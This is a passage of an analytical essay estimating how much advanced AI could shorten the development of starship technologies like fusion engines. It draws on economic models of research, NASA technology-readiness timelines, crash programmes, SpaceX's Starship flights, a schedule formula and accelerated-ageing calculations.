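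Estimates for AI research conflict. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* describes a study that estimated the equivalent parameter under two definitions of "compute". The value is positive, which would mean no cap, when compute means all the computing power used for research, but it is very different when compute means the scale of the largest experiments. Nobody seems to have estimated θ for fusion or propulsion, so the table is more useful for showing how much the gain depends on θ than for predicting the gain in either field.

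### Why cheaper research may not be faster

Jones's model measures progress per dollar, not calendar time. Money can buy more test stands but cannot shorten a test that has to run for a year.

Suppose an engine programme needs five test rounds, each consisting of design, construction, testing and analysis. Ignoring construction time, each round takes a year of design and analysis and a year of endurance testing. Design and analysis use up 70% of the money. If AI makes them free and instant, Jones's cap at θ = −1 allows up to 11 times as much progress per dollar. But the five years of endurance testing remain, so the programme only shrinks from ten years to five. To go faster, the team has to use its savings to learn more from each round. If extra test stands let it finish in three rounds instead of five, the programme takes three years.

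Amdahl's law gives the right answer here if p is a share of the time, which can be very different from the share of the money. A sample that sits in a radiation chamber for a year may cost little to monitor, but everyone has to wait for it. A project's budget is therefore a poor guide to how long the project would take after AGI.

Liang treats human judgement as the part of the work AI cannot speed up, and adds physical delays as a further limit. AGI would by definition remove most of the need for human judgement, but the physical delays would remain.

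Even the gain per dollar may be smaller than the cap suggests. Jones assumes that the prices of labour and equipment stay the same, which is reasonable while research makes up only about 3% of the economy. But in Case 1, millions of AI experts would compete for today's laboratories and technicians. This would presumably drive up the price of test-stand time sharply, so the money saved on thinking would buy less of it than Jones assumes.

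### How much research can happen at once

More researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time. Phil Trammell, the economist who suggested that the benefit of extra researchers levels off early, bases his argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) on this point. He treats useful research effort as the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current methods can divide, coordinate and put back together.

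His example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them more cheaply or quickly. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them into practice and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, which would raise the limit on how fast they could improve the factory, but somebody would have to develop it first.

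Experiments and equipment could stop research from accelerating long before AI labour runs out. If a fusion project can use only a hundred times today's effort, the ten-million-fold growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario would speed it up no more than hundredfold growth would. With their λ of 0.75, the project would speed up at most 32-fold (100^0.75 ≈ 32).

What happens next depends on how fast the ability to divide up research improves. Trammell describes three possibilities:

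- It improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The standard models then hold and progress can explode.
- It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general. Progress still explodes, only more slowly.
- It improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, past growth rates can't show where the other limit lies. He suggests measuring it by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping. In the test he has in mind, the agents would try to make a small language model cheaper to train, which would show little about engines.

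He also distinguishes two reasons why research is hard to divide. One is coordination, where AI has obvious advantages because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share results without years of training. The other is serial depth, the number of test rounds that must happen in sequence because each needs the last one's result. Better coordination doesn't reduce this number. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a huge sprint project on AGI would make sense, draws a similar distinction. Money helps most when a project can pursue several approaches at once, and least when it has to solve its problems in order or wait for long physical tests.

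Extra equipment can reduce serial depth to some extent. Suppose engineers want to find the highest temperature at which a wall material survives for a year, to within a thousandth of the possible range. With one test stand, they test the middle of the range, rule out half of it and repeat, which takes ten year-long rounds. Nine stands can cut the range to a tenth in each round, so the search takes three years. With 31 stands it takes two years, and with 999 it takes one. Each further year saved requires many more stands, and no number of stands can bring the search below a year, because each test lasts that long.

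This works so well only because the engineers know what they are looking for. If the wall survives the heat but sheds dust that spoils the plasma, they have to redesign it and start again. In Case 2, many more facilities would help a great deal with problems that engineers can list in advance and much less with those they discover as they work.

### Evidence from biomedical laboratories

The most direct attempt to estimate how much AI could speed up physical research comes from medicine. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. It concludes that current AI could make both cognitive and laboratory work about twice as fast, and that future AI might speed up cognitive tasks 100-fold and physical ones 25-fold.

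They then add back the time that nothing can shorten:

total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + fixed time

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which are fixed because cells or animals need that long to grow. If only the cognitive work speeds up, 100-fold, the project takes about 12 months, which is roughly Case 1. If the other nine months of laboratory work also speed up 25-fold, as they might in Case 2, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and three of those months are the fixed part. An engineering project could easily have a longer fixed part. If it needed a twelve-month endurance test instead of the three months of growth, the same speed-ups would shorten it from 45 months to about 12.6, or only 3.6-fold.

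Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge the estimates of future speed-ups against projects they had led. Seven of the eight thought the 25-fold estimate for carrying out experiments was too high, and seven thought the same of the 100-fold estimate for generating hypotheses. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought 100-fold was too high for that step too. They found large gains more plausible for writing papers and getting ethics approval. The sample is very small, and experts can underestimate changes to their own field. Still, their doubts are strongest about the steps that matter most to an engineering programme, which doesn't need to publish its results before it can develop an engine.

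Some of the reported speed-ups also measure throughput, the number of experiments finished per day, rather than how long each one takes. In one study described by Hebenstreit and colleagues, a robotic chemistry system did 688 experiments in eight days. A person would have needed about half a day for each, so they put the speed-up at around 40-fold. But the system handled 16 samples in parallel. If it kept all 16 places full day and night, each experiment still took about four and a half hours, roughly half a working day. A chemist who needed the result of one experiment before planning the next would have gained almost nothing except the ability to run experiments overnight.

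Other robotic laboratories show how much automation can increase throughput. *Infrastructure First* (2026) describes a robot scientist called Adam that could start up to 1,000 biology experiments in a day, and a system that could make 6,048 thin films for electronic devices in a day. These rates are possible because the samples are small, cheap and alike. According to DeBardeleben's *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), laboratories in which AI picks and runs each experiment are most useful where people can standardise samples, procedures and instruments, and less useful in fields that depend on large facilities or unique observations. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does both kinds of research.

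Starship development would include both kinds. Engineers could test thousands of small samples of sail material or shielding in automated laboratories. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that companies could sell such tests as services that AI orders through software, and predicts that each field's speed-up will depend on how well it can remove bottlenecks in checking results. But a full-size fusion engine is a single large machine. The 25-fold estimate comes mainly from small samples, so it may be reasonable for materials screening but has little bearing on how fast anyone could build and test the engine. The formula applies to both if the fixed time includes slow engineering processes such as wear, radiation damage and the flight itself.

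### Could better thinking get round the limits?

AI that can design engines can also decide which ones to test and analyse the results, so the steps around an experiment should take less effort too. DeBardeleben accepts this point but replies that a model cannot use a measurement that nobody has made. He describes a study in which an AI system built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 steps. After a few hundred steps, new concepts no longer took the system further from its starting point, though it kept finding new links between concepts. At some stage, running an experiment may be more useful than further reasoning.

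Choosing better experiments, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also count on, is probably the safest way to speed up research. Amodei notes that a well-designed first round of experiments can let the second go straight to the key questions. This can reduce serial depth even in Case 1, because it needs no new equipment. But if every proposal rests on the same mistaken assumption, a laboratory that always picks the most promising one may spend years refining a bad design, and this risk grows with the number of AI copies. DeBardeleben therefore wants facilities to reserve some of their time for experiments that could prove the prevailing view wrong. This leaves less time for other tests in the short run but may avoid a much longer delay.

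Simulation could save more, since a simulated test needs no hardware. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, places engineering between software and medicine. Engineers get fast feedback from equations and simulators but still need physical tests to confirm that the models are accurate. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is more pessimistic. He argues that the relevant data does not exist for most tasks, so even an AI that could learn a thousand times as much from each example would learn nothing. His main reason is that success often depends on what voters, customers or rivals will do, which no simulator captures.

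That reason applies only weakly to a starship, because the behavior of a plasma doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and follows laws that physicists mostly know. Simulations can therefore extrapolate a long way from existing measurements. But they are least reliable in conditions nobody has measured, and a new engine has to work in those conditions.

A third hope is that AI will find a way round the bottleneck itself. Amodei expects physical limits to hold AI back severely at first, then less and less as it invents new methods and tools. Some readers who discussed his essay online thought this too cautious. One asked how anybody could be sure that most of these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided, when AI would put more thought into them than civilisation has put into any topic. Another argued that humanoid robots alone could make experiments at least ten times as fast. In one example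 from Hebenstreit and colleagues' review, an automated materials laboratory reportedly cut the time for sintering, which hardens a powder by heating it, from between two and six hours to ten minutes, making the physical step itself 12 to 36 times as fast.

Replacing the remaining human work also raises Jones's cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a cap of the same form for AI research. With its values, AI that does 90% of the tasks could raise research output at most about 370-fold, and AI that does 99% could raise it more than 100,000-fold. The calculation covers only labour and leaves out the computing power that experiments need. In hardware research, the robots of Case 2 could reduce the human share of the work in the same way, but they could not shorten the tests.

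Case 3 is the hardest to bound. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that models that count only researchers could underestimate the effect of smarter AI. Trammell also says that his limit does not cover gains from growing intelligence. A much smarter AI might see at once that the endurance test is unnecessary, or invent an instrument that detects the first signs of damage after a month.

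Such an instrument takes time to build, so whether it saves time overall depends on how many tests remain. If it takes two years to build and cuts each test from a year to a month, it saves no time on a programme with only two tests left. With ten tests left and no other delays, it cuts the programme from ten years to less than three. The team also has to show that damage after a month predicts damage after a year, which requires at least one component that has run for the full year.

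## How long past aerospace and nuclear technologies took to mature

Turning a tenfold speed-up into a date requires knowing how long the work would otherwise have taken. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the time that similar projects took in the past. They choose a group of projects, measure each from the same starting milestone to the same end milestone, and find the median duration and the spread. They then adjust for AI, but only for the kinds of work that AI can speed up.

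### Nineteen NASA technologies

Some of the most useful data come from a 1999 study for NASA's Langley Research Center, in which Peisen and colleagues asked NASA staff how long 19 aeronautics technologies had taken to climb each step of the technology readiness level (TRL) scale. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reprints the answers. The technologies range from grooves in runways to the tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and then swivels its rotors to fly like a plane. Seven of the 19 have no times beyond TRL 6. The table gives medians and ranges calculated from the individual times.

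| Step | Technologies | Median, years | Range, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 1 to 2 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.2–5 |
| TRL 2 to 3 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.1–5 |
| TRL 3 to 4 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.1–7.5 |
| TRL 4 to 5 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.2–4 |
| TRL 5 to 6 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.1–22 |
| TRL 6 to 7 | 12 | 1.3 | 0–8 |
| TRL 7 to 8 | 12 | 1.4 | 0–12 |
| TRL 8 to 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 0–11 |
| **TRL 1 to 6** | 19 | 5.5 | 1.5–28 |
| **TRL 3 to 9** | 12 | 12 | 2.3–43 |
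| **TRL 1 to 9** | 12 | 14.4 | 3.4–47 |

The median times for the eight steps add up to less than nine years, but the median technology took more than 14 years to complete them all. Most technologies stalled at some step, and the slowest step typically took about a third of the total time. The supercritical wing, which reduces drag near the speed of sound, spent 12 of its 19.5 years between TRL 7 and 8. Adding up typical step times therefore gives too short a schedule, so forecasters should use total durations instead.

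For the same reason, a technology at TRL 6 is not necessarily two thirds of the way to maturity. Fahimian and Behdinan (2017), in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design*, note that the numbers only rank the levels, and letters would do just as well. As an example of a company skipping the last steps, they describe the 702 satellite, which went into space with solar panels at TRL 6. The panels later lost power, and the owners of six satellites filed insurance claims for $1.04 billion.

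The twelve fully recorded technologies took a median of only three years to complete the first two steps, where thinking should matter most. If AI had completed those steps overnight, the median time to TRL 9 would still have been about 12 years. El-Khoury and Kenley find that technologies that moved quickly through the first steps tended to stay fast up to TRL 5, but not beyond TRL 6. They suggest this may be because the work then passes from research laboratories to product developers.

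These figures are rough because NASA staff were recalling events from memory and the researchers smoothed some of the answers. A graphite-fibre engine bushing, for example, is recorded as taking exactly 1.9 years for each of the eight steps, which looks like a remembered total divided by eight. There are also only twelve complete cases, so a standard 95% interval for the median total runs from 8 to 19.5 years. El-Khoury and Kenley also have data on 582 US Army technologies, but those dates come from plans, so they show how long people expected the work to take.

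Most of the 19 are also parts or techniques, not whole vehicles. A starship engine would need many such parts to mature and then work together, so 14 years is more likely too short than too long.

### The comparison with nuclear sites

NASA's list contains no reactors, and a fusion programme might follow a different timetable from an aircraft programme. In *It's All Rocket Science*, Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012) looked at 25 technologies that the US Department of Energy developed to make leftover weapons material safe, including furnaces, storage containers and chemical treatments, and found that their maturation times were statistically similar to NASA's. In a typical entry in the department's records, the equipment was about two years from entering service. NASA's twelve technologies took a median of two years to get from TRL 5 to 7.

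This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The department had scored maturity on its own scale, so Crépin and colleagues tried 33 ways of converting the scores to TRLs and chose one partly because it made the two sets of times match. They compared only the steps from TRL 5 to 7 and from 6 to 7. Their tests found no clear difference, but with so few cases they could easily have missed a real one. The department's technologies also entered service at TRL 7, as one-of-a-kind equipment that had passed a safety review.

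The comparison suggests that nuclear work is not always slower than aerospace work. But a furnace for treating plutonium is weak evidence of how long a fusion reactor would take to mature, because the reactor's inner wall has to withstand years of neutron bombardment.

### GPS, from Sputnik to full service

GPS is closer in scale to a starship technology because it needed rockets, satellites, clocks and receivers to work together. Crépin and colleagues include this timeline in the slides for their paper.

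| TRL | Event | Years since TRL 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers work out Sputnik's orbit from shifts in its radio signal, and realise that a satellite in a known orbit could reveal a receiver's position | 0 |
| 2 | Transit becomes the first satellite navigation system | 6.0 |
| 3 | Timation demonstrates navigation in three dimensions | 11.0 |
| 4 | The Air Force and Navy develop and test their first satellites | 12.1 |
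| 5 | Engineers test receivers with simulated satellites | 14.1 |
| 6 | A first-generation GPS satellite works with receivers | 16.3 |
| 7 | Three second-generation satellites work with receivers | 19.6 |
| 8 | GPS has enough satellites for initial service | 21.4 |
| 9 | GPS enters full service with 24 satellites | 22.7 |

Reaching TRL 3 took 11 of the 22.7 years. In that time the US Navy had to build, launch and track the Transit and Timation satellites, which AI could not have done in weeks. Reaching even a low TRL can require a great deal of hardware when an idea can only be tested in space. The remaining 11.7 years, from TRL 3 to 9, are close to NASA's median of 12.

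GPS reached full service in 1995, more than 37 years after Sputnik's launch in October 1957. The timeline's total of 22.7 years is about 15 years shorter. It may count only periods of active development, but the slides do not explain the difference. Estimates of calendar time based on GPS should therefore start from 37 years, though the 22.7 figure may be a better guide to the amount of work.

### What the crash programmes achieved

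Governments have sometimes gone much faster. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo put people on the Moon.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 1942, when the US Army set up the project | May 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal |
| Success | First bomb test, July 1945 | First landing, July 1969 |
| Duration | Just under 3 years | Just over 8 years |
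| Peak spending | About 0.4% of US GDP, in 1944 | About 0.4% of US GDP, in 1966 |
| Peak workforce | About 130,000 | About 400,000 |
| Parallel designs | Several ways to enrich uranium, reactors to make plutonium, and two types of bomb | Three routes to the Moon, compared mostly on paper |
| Knowledge in hand | Fission, the discovery of plutonium, and early theory of the bomb | Orbital rockets, and a large engine already under test |

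Much of the Manhattan Project's speed came from working on several approaches before anyone knew which would work. Los Alamos first planned to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group there tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously so often that the bomb would blow itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this danger, but nobody could measure it until a reactor had produced enough plutonium. Los Alamos dropped the design that July and turned to implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. A small team had been working on implosion since 1943, which helped the laboratory carry out the first test a year after the switch.

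The engineers also allowed for mistakes. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut down soon after starting because xenon, a product of fission, was absorbing its neutrons. The engineers had included about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, so they could add uranium instead of building a new reactor.

Apollo explored fewer options in hardware but saved time on flight tests. The first Saturn V launch, in November 1967, used three live stages, whereas a more cautious programme would have tested them one at a time. The rocket's third flight carried astronauts around the Moon. But engineers needed about 2,000 full-scale firings on the ground to cure violent pressure waves in the main engine's combustion chamber. They set off small bombs inside the running engine to see whether combustion would become steady again with a new design.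 AI with better simulations might have ruled out many of those designs in advance.

Neither programme needed the long tests that a starship would. An atomic bomb has to work once, for a fraction of a second. The Saturn V's main engines ran for less than three minutes, and the first landing mission lasted eight days. Both programmes are therefore better evidence of how fast people can design and build a machine than of how fast they can prove it will run for decades. Apollo also stopped flying crews for 21 months after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in January 1967, a delay that an uncrewed probe would avoid.

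### Starship, a rocket that learns by flying

SpaceX's Starship is a two-stage rocket for reaching orbit and travelling within the Solar System, and SpaceX intends to recover and reuse both stages. The company tests by flying early, accepting failures and changing the design. Between the first full flight in April 2023 and the fifteenth in November 2026, launches were 93 days apart on average.

The time between Starship flights varied with how much SpaceX changed. About seven months passed between Flight 11 and Flight 12, which introduced the third version of the rocket on 22 May 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required SpaceX to lead a mishap investigation before the next launch (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026). According to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16*,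 the agency closed the investigation in time for Flight 13 to launch as early as 16 July, eight weeks after Flight 12. *SpaceX targets July 16 for Starship Flight 13, reveals what went wrong* (Dinner, 2026) describes the planned mission as similar to the previous one.

Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that Starship first reached orbit on Flight 14, on 28 September, and released 26 satellites, but that SpaceX cut the mission short after an engine shut down early. Some earlier flights had come close to orbital speed. Flight 15 followed 46 days later, on 13 November. Its upper stage reached orbit, released another 26 satellites and returned to the launch tower, whose mechanical arms caught it. This was the first catch of a Starship returning from space, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026),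 but SpaceX lost the booster and so missed its goal of catching both stages.

SpaceX had planned to launch Starship's Flight 16 from Florida. Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*, expects the flight in December but reports that it may instead repeat Flight 15 from Texas, with the first Florida launch slipping to February. Starship can already deliver satellites, as a real mission requires, but it has not reached TRL 9 as a fully reusable rocket because SpaceX has yet to recover both stages from one flight.

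SpaceX spends little of the time between launches flying. Flight 15 was due to last about 22 hours, roughly 2% of the 46 days since the previous launch. The rest went on analysis, construction, repairs, ground tests and getting permission to fly. AI and robots could shorten much of that work, but they couldn't shorten a year-long endurance test in the same way.

### Thinking, building, testing and waiting

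Thinking, building, testing and waiting overlap in these projects, since an engineer may redesign one part while another is on the test stand. The records therefore don't show exactly how much time each activity took, but they give some idea of how much time AI labour could have saved.

An AI could have saved some thinking time in the development of the atomic bomb. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235 could sustain an explosive chain reaction. An AI might have done that calculation within days of the discovery of fission, 15 months earlier. But their answer was about eighty times too low, because nobody had properly measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. A faster calculation would have produced the wrong number sooner, although it might also have persuaded governments to start measuring.

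Construction took up about half of the time between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, and better designs or robots could have shortened it. Of the aerospace and nuclear tests, AI could most plausibly have reduced the number of Saturn engine firings.

Waiting is the hardest part to interpret, because some of it has technical causes. Ford took 16 years to bring voice-activated car controls from TRL 3 to a production Jaguar, according to a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The controls stayed in early development for the first ten years, until processors were fast enough, memory was cheap and customers wanted more features. The remaining work took six years. More engineers working on voice controls could not have removed the wait for processors, but faster progress in computing would have. A starship depends on many other technologies in the same way, and its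 development can be delayed until they are ready.

Other waits come from a lack of money or interest. The tiltrotor's 22 years between TRL 5 and 6 match the gap between the first flights of two experimental aircraft, Bell's XV-3 in 1955 and XV-15 in 1977. Engineers spent part of that time learning to control dangerous vibrations in the rotors, but NASA and the Army did not order the XV-15 until 1973. Counting all 22 years as technical work would make tiltrotors seem much harder to develop than they were. Since political delays are outside the question here, the years without funding should be subtracted from the estimate before applying any speed-up from AI.

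NASA's median time from TRL 3 to TRL 9 is 12 years. Eliminating thinking and waiting would cut that to two years only if they took up ten of the twelve. If they took up half the time, six years of building and testing would remain, and that work would have to go three times as fast to fit into two years.

### Late starts and missing failures

The choice of starting point can change a base rate as much as AI might. Apollo landed on the Moon eight years after Kennedy's announcement, but 14 years after the Air Force began work in 1955 on what became the program's main rocket engine. Starship reached orbit less than three and a half years after its first full flight, but ten years after Elon Musk presented an early version of the design in 2016. The shorter figures are useful only for a technology that is equally far along, such as a rocket whose engines have already fired, and not for a fusion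 engine that exists only on paper.

How long a programme takes also depends on how mature its technologies are at the start. GAO found that programmes rarely stay on time and within budget if they begin developing a product before its key technologies are ready. A famous eight-year programme may therefore have been fast partly because others had already done some of the slow work.

NASA's list is also biased towards success. It contains only technologies that reached TRL 6 or 9, so it cannot show how often attempts fail. Crash programmes can fail too. The Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972 and never flew again, and NASA's nuclear rocket programme of the same period ended without a flight.

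Failed designs can add years to development. Suppose a successful design takes 12 years, each design has a 50% chance of success, and it takes six years to discover that a design has failed. A team that tries one design at a time will average one failure before it succeeds, so development will take 18 years on average. If the team develops two designs at once, and starts another pair only when both fail, the average falls to 14 years. With four at once, it falls to about 12.4 years.

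The calculation assumes that the team can build and test all four at the same time, and that they do not share a flaw.

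## Building a schedule from design, construction and test rounds

Nobody has built a fusion engine, a factory that copies itself, or anything similar, so records of past projects are a weak guide to how long they would take to develop. Forecasters also need an estimate based on the work required, which they can make by counting the rounds of design, construction and testing and asking how much AI would shorten each part of a round.

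### From a list of unknowns to a date

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the unknowns that only hardware can settle. Engineers can calculate how much power a pump needs, but they have to run its bearings to learn how fast they wear.
2. Put the unknowns in order of dependence. Nobody can test a bearing before choosing a material for it.
3. Count n, the number of rounds on the longest chain, which is the project's serial depth.
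4. Split a typical round into design and analysis (D), construction (B) and testing (Q).
5. Estimate how many times faster each part could go, and add up the results:

T = n(D/a + B/b + Q/c)

T is the total time, and a, b and c are the speed-ups for design, construction and testing.

As an invented example, take a pump that has to move liquid metal around a reactor for decades. The engineers expect to need four rounds to find a bearing material, three to make a bearing that holds the shaft steady at full speed, and three to get the complete pump working. The motor's insulation needs another five rounds, but a second team can do those during the bearing work, so n is 10 rather than 15.

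If each of the ten rounds takes 12 months of design and analysis, 9 months of construction and 3 months of testing, the pump takes 20 years. If AI makes design 100 times as fast and construction three times as fast, but testing takes as long as before, each round shrinks from 24 months to just over six and the pump takes 5.1 years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

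| Assumptions | Months per round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 24 | 20 years |
| a = 100, b = 1, c = 1 | 12.1 | 10.1 years |
| a = 100, b = 3, c = 1 | 6.1 | 5.1 years |
| The same, with instant design | 6.0 | 5.0 years |
| The same as row 3, with b = 10 | 4.0 | 3.4 years |
| The same as row 3, with 12-month tests | 15.1 | 12.6 years |
| The same as row 3, with five rounds | 6.1 | 2.6 years |

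Once design is 100 times as fast, making it instant shortens a five-year schedule by about five weeks, as Amdahl's law would predict, while halving the number of rounds shortens it by two and a half years.

The three cases differ mainly in b and n, because a is large in all of them. Capable robots raise b. Extra facilities let a team learn more from each round, which lowers n, and Case 3's greater intelligence could lower it further.

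Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, gives some idea of b. It estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, with roughly a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from people moving into manual jobs. But twice as many workers can make twice as many pumps a year without finishing any one pump sooner, so b in Case 1 is probably well below ten. According to the note, doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years, about 50 times as fast as now. This would be very expensive and would probably need new technology. For Case 2, a b of 3 therefore seems reasonable, but 50 seems too high, at least at first.

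The least certain number is n, the number of rounds. Engineers can only plan rounds for problems they foresee, so the number of redesigns a similar part needed is a better guide to n than their plan.

AI speed-ups can also change which chain takes longest. Suppose each insulation round takes 12 months of design, 3 of construction and 12 of testing, because the insulation has to sit in the heat for a year. Before AI, the five insulation rounds take 135 months and the seven bearing rounds take 168, so the bearings determine when work on the complete pump can start. With the speed-ups from the third row of the table, the bearings take 43 months but the insulation takes 66. Work on the complete pump now has to wait for the insulation, and the total rises from 5.1 years to 7. A forecaster who applied the speed-ups only to the bearings would miss this, so every chain with long tests needs its own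 calculation.

### Getting by with fewer rounds

The simplest way to save rounds is to test many variants at once. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set of 2,121 catalyst compositions that researchers had collected with high-throughput equipment. Another team later replayed the data to see how many measurements an algorithm would need if it chose each sample based on earlier results. The algorithm could find the best catalysts with up to 20 times fewer experiments than random choice.

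However, the algorithm may take longer. A laboratory with enough equipment could measure all 2,121 samples in one round, whereas an algorithm that picks one sample at a time might need a hundred rounds to find an equally good catalyst. Testing every sample saves time when samples are small and cheap. Nobody could build 2,121 fusion engines, so engineers have to choose a few designs carefully and wait for the results.

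Simulation can replace whole rounds. Some of the clearest evidence comes from chip design, where engineers already do most of their testing in software. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *CHIA*, asked an AI model to raise the top clock speed of an existing processor design. The model read a report on the slowest chain of logic, rewrote the design and passed it to ordinary engineering software. That software checked that the processor still worked and estimated its new speed. In less than five days of running, the estimated clock speed rose from about 47 to 95 megahertz. The processor did slightly less work per clock cycle, so its overall speed rose by a factor of 1.97. The AI cost $202. Cui and colleagues say that working through even one such chain can take a person days of concentrated work.

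They also ran every version through software for a newer commercial manufacturing process, without showing the AI the results. On that process, the first change improved the slowest chain by about 70%, but none of the later ones helped, because the AI had been solving problems peculiar to the older process. If a simulation differs from the real machine as the older process differed from the newer one, a team can do ten quick rounds and find that only the first was useful.

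Chips are also an easy case because their designers have accurate models of how transistors behave. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* discusses a harder case, the touch sensors that would give robots better hands. AI could suggest where to place the sensors and how to wire them, but simulation would be an imperfect substitute for testing how the material holds up to a month of intense use. According to the essay, very good AI would reduce the number of prototypes but not eliminate them.

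### Making each round shorter

Better instruments can get an answer sooner from the same hardware. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, plan to do this for 3D-printed metal. Measuring the metal's strength under tension requires cutting out a bar and stretching it until it breaks. A hardness test, which presses a point into the surface, is much quicker, and within one family of alloys the two results usually rise and fall together. The hardness test fails when the metal contains hidden pores, because it doesn't detect these weak spots where the bar would break. An AI agent would therefore rely on the quick result only when the estimated uncertainty is low, and order the full test otherwise. Hur and Lee have not yet measured how much time this saves.

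They also cite AI models that determine a metal's make-up from an X-ray pattern about 100 times as fast as the standard method. This shortens the analysis, which belongs under D in the formula, but doesn't change the time needed to print and heat-treat the sample.

Smaller test articles shorten construction, and often testing too. Drug companies choose temperatures, nutrients and oxygen levels by growing cells in miniature bioreactors, which predict full-scale results well enough to be useful. Small rocket engines are a less reliable guide to large ones, because pressure waves take longer to cross a wide combustion chamber than a narrow one. A design that burns smoothly in a small engine can therefore shake a larger one apart. A team can use small models to reject bad designs, but it still needs some rounds at full size.

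Teams can also overlap stages. In one of the processor projects, Cui and colleagues had computers generate test programs while the AI was still writing the design. Hardware teams can guess a test's result and start building the next prototype before the test ends. In the pump example, construction and testing each take three months after the speed-ups. If every guess were right, nearly all construction would happen during tests and the programme would take about 2.9 years. If half the guesses were wrong and the team had to rebuild those prototypes, it would take about four years. Overlap therefore saves the most time when test results are easy to predict, but teams also learn the least from those tests.

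### Accelerated ageing

For a machine that has to last decades, the most valuable saving would be a shorter endurance test. Many parts fail through slow chemical changes that heat speeds up, so engineers test them hot and convert the result with the Arrhenius equation. The acceleration factor, which plays the role of c in the schedule formula, is:

factor = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

T_use and T_stress are the temperatures in service and in the test, in kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the reaction responds to heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

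Take an electronic part with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts that will run at 55 °C and goes through its test at 125 °C:

1. The temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvin, so the bracket (1/T_use − 1/T_stress) comes to 0.000536.
2. Eₐ/k is about 8,120, and multiplying the two gives 4.35.
3. The exponential of 4.35 is about 78.

A common test in the chip industry runs for 1,000 hours at 125 °C. Assuming chips age about 78 times faster at that temperature than at 55 °C, the test is equivalent to almost nine years at 55 °C. Reproducing the aging from a 42-year voyage to Proxima Centauri at 55 °C would take six and a half months.

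The factor depends heavily on the activation energy. It is 22 at 0.5 electronvolts and about 500 at 1.0, so a seemingly small error in that energy can cut a 42-year guarantee to 12 years.

A more serious problem is that the equation describes only one failure mechanism. Suppose the part has a second weakness, with an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts, that would break it after 20 years at 55 °C. Heat speeds up this mechanism only about 6.5-fold, so the six-and-a-half-month test reproduces only three and a half years of its effects. The part would pass the test and then fail about halfway to Proxima Centauri.

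Heat can also cause a failure that would never happen in service. If a plastic seal softens at 110 °C, every part with that seal fails at 125 °C. The time to failure then depends on how the plastic softens, so putting that time into the equation gives a meaningless lifetime for 55 °C.

Engineers can guard against both errors by testing at several temperatures. If the same mechanism causes failure at every temperature, a plot of the logarithm of lifetime against 1/T is a straight line. A bend suggests that the mechanism has changed. Engineers can also open the failed parts to see whether they all broke in the same way. But the mechanisms that heat accelerates least show up most clearly in the cooler tests, which take the longest. Heat does not reproduce damage from radiation or from repeated starts and stops, so these need separate tests.

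### What automated laboratories have achieved

Self-driving laboratories show how far machines can already speed up physical research. They choose, run and analyse experiments without human help, and use each set of results to choose the next experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robot that screened chemicals for possible drugs in the 2010s.

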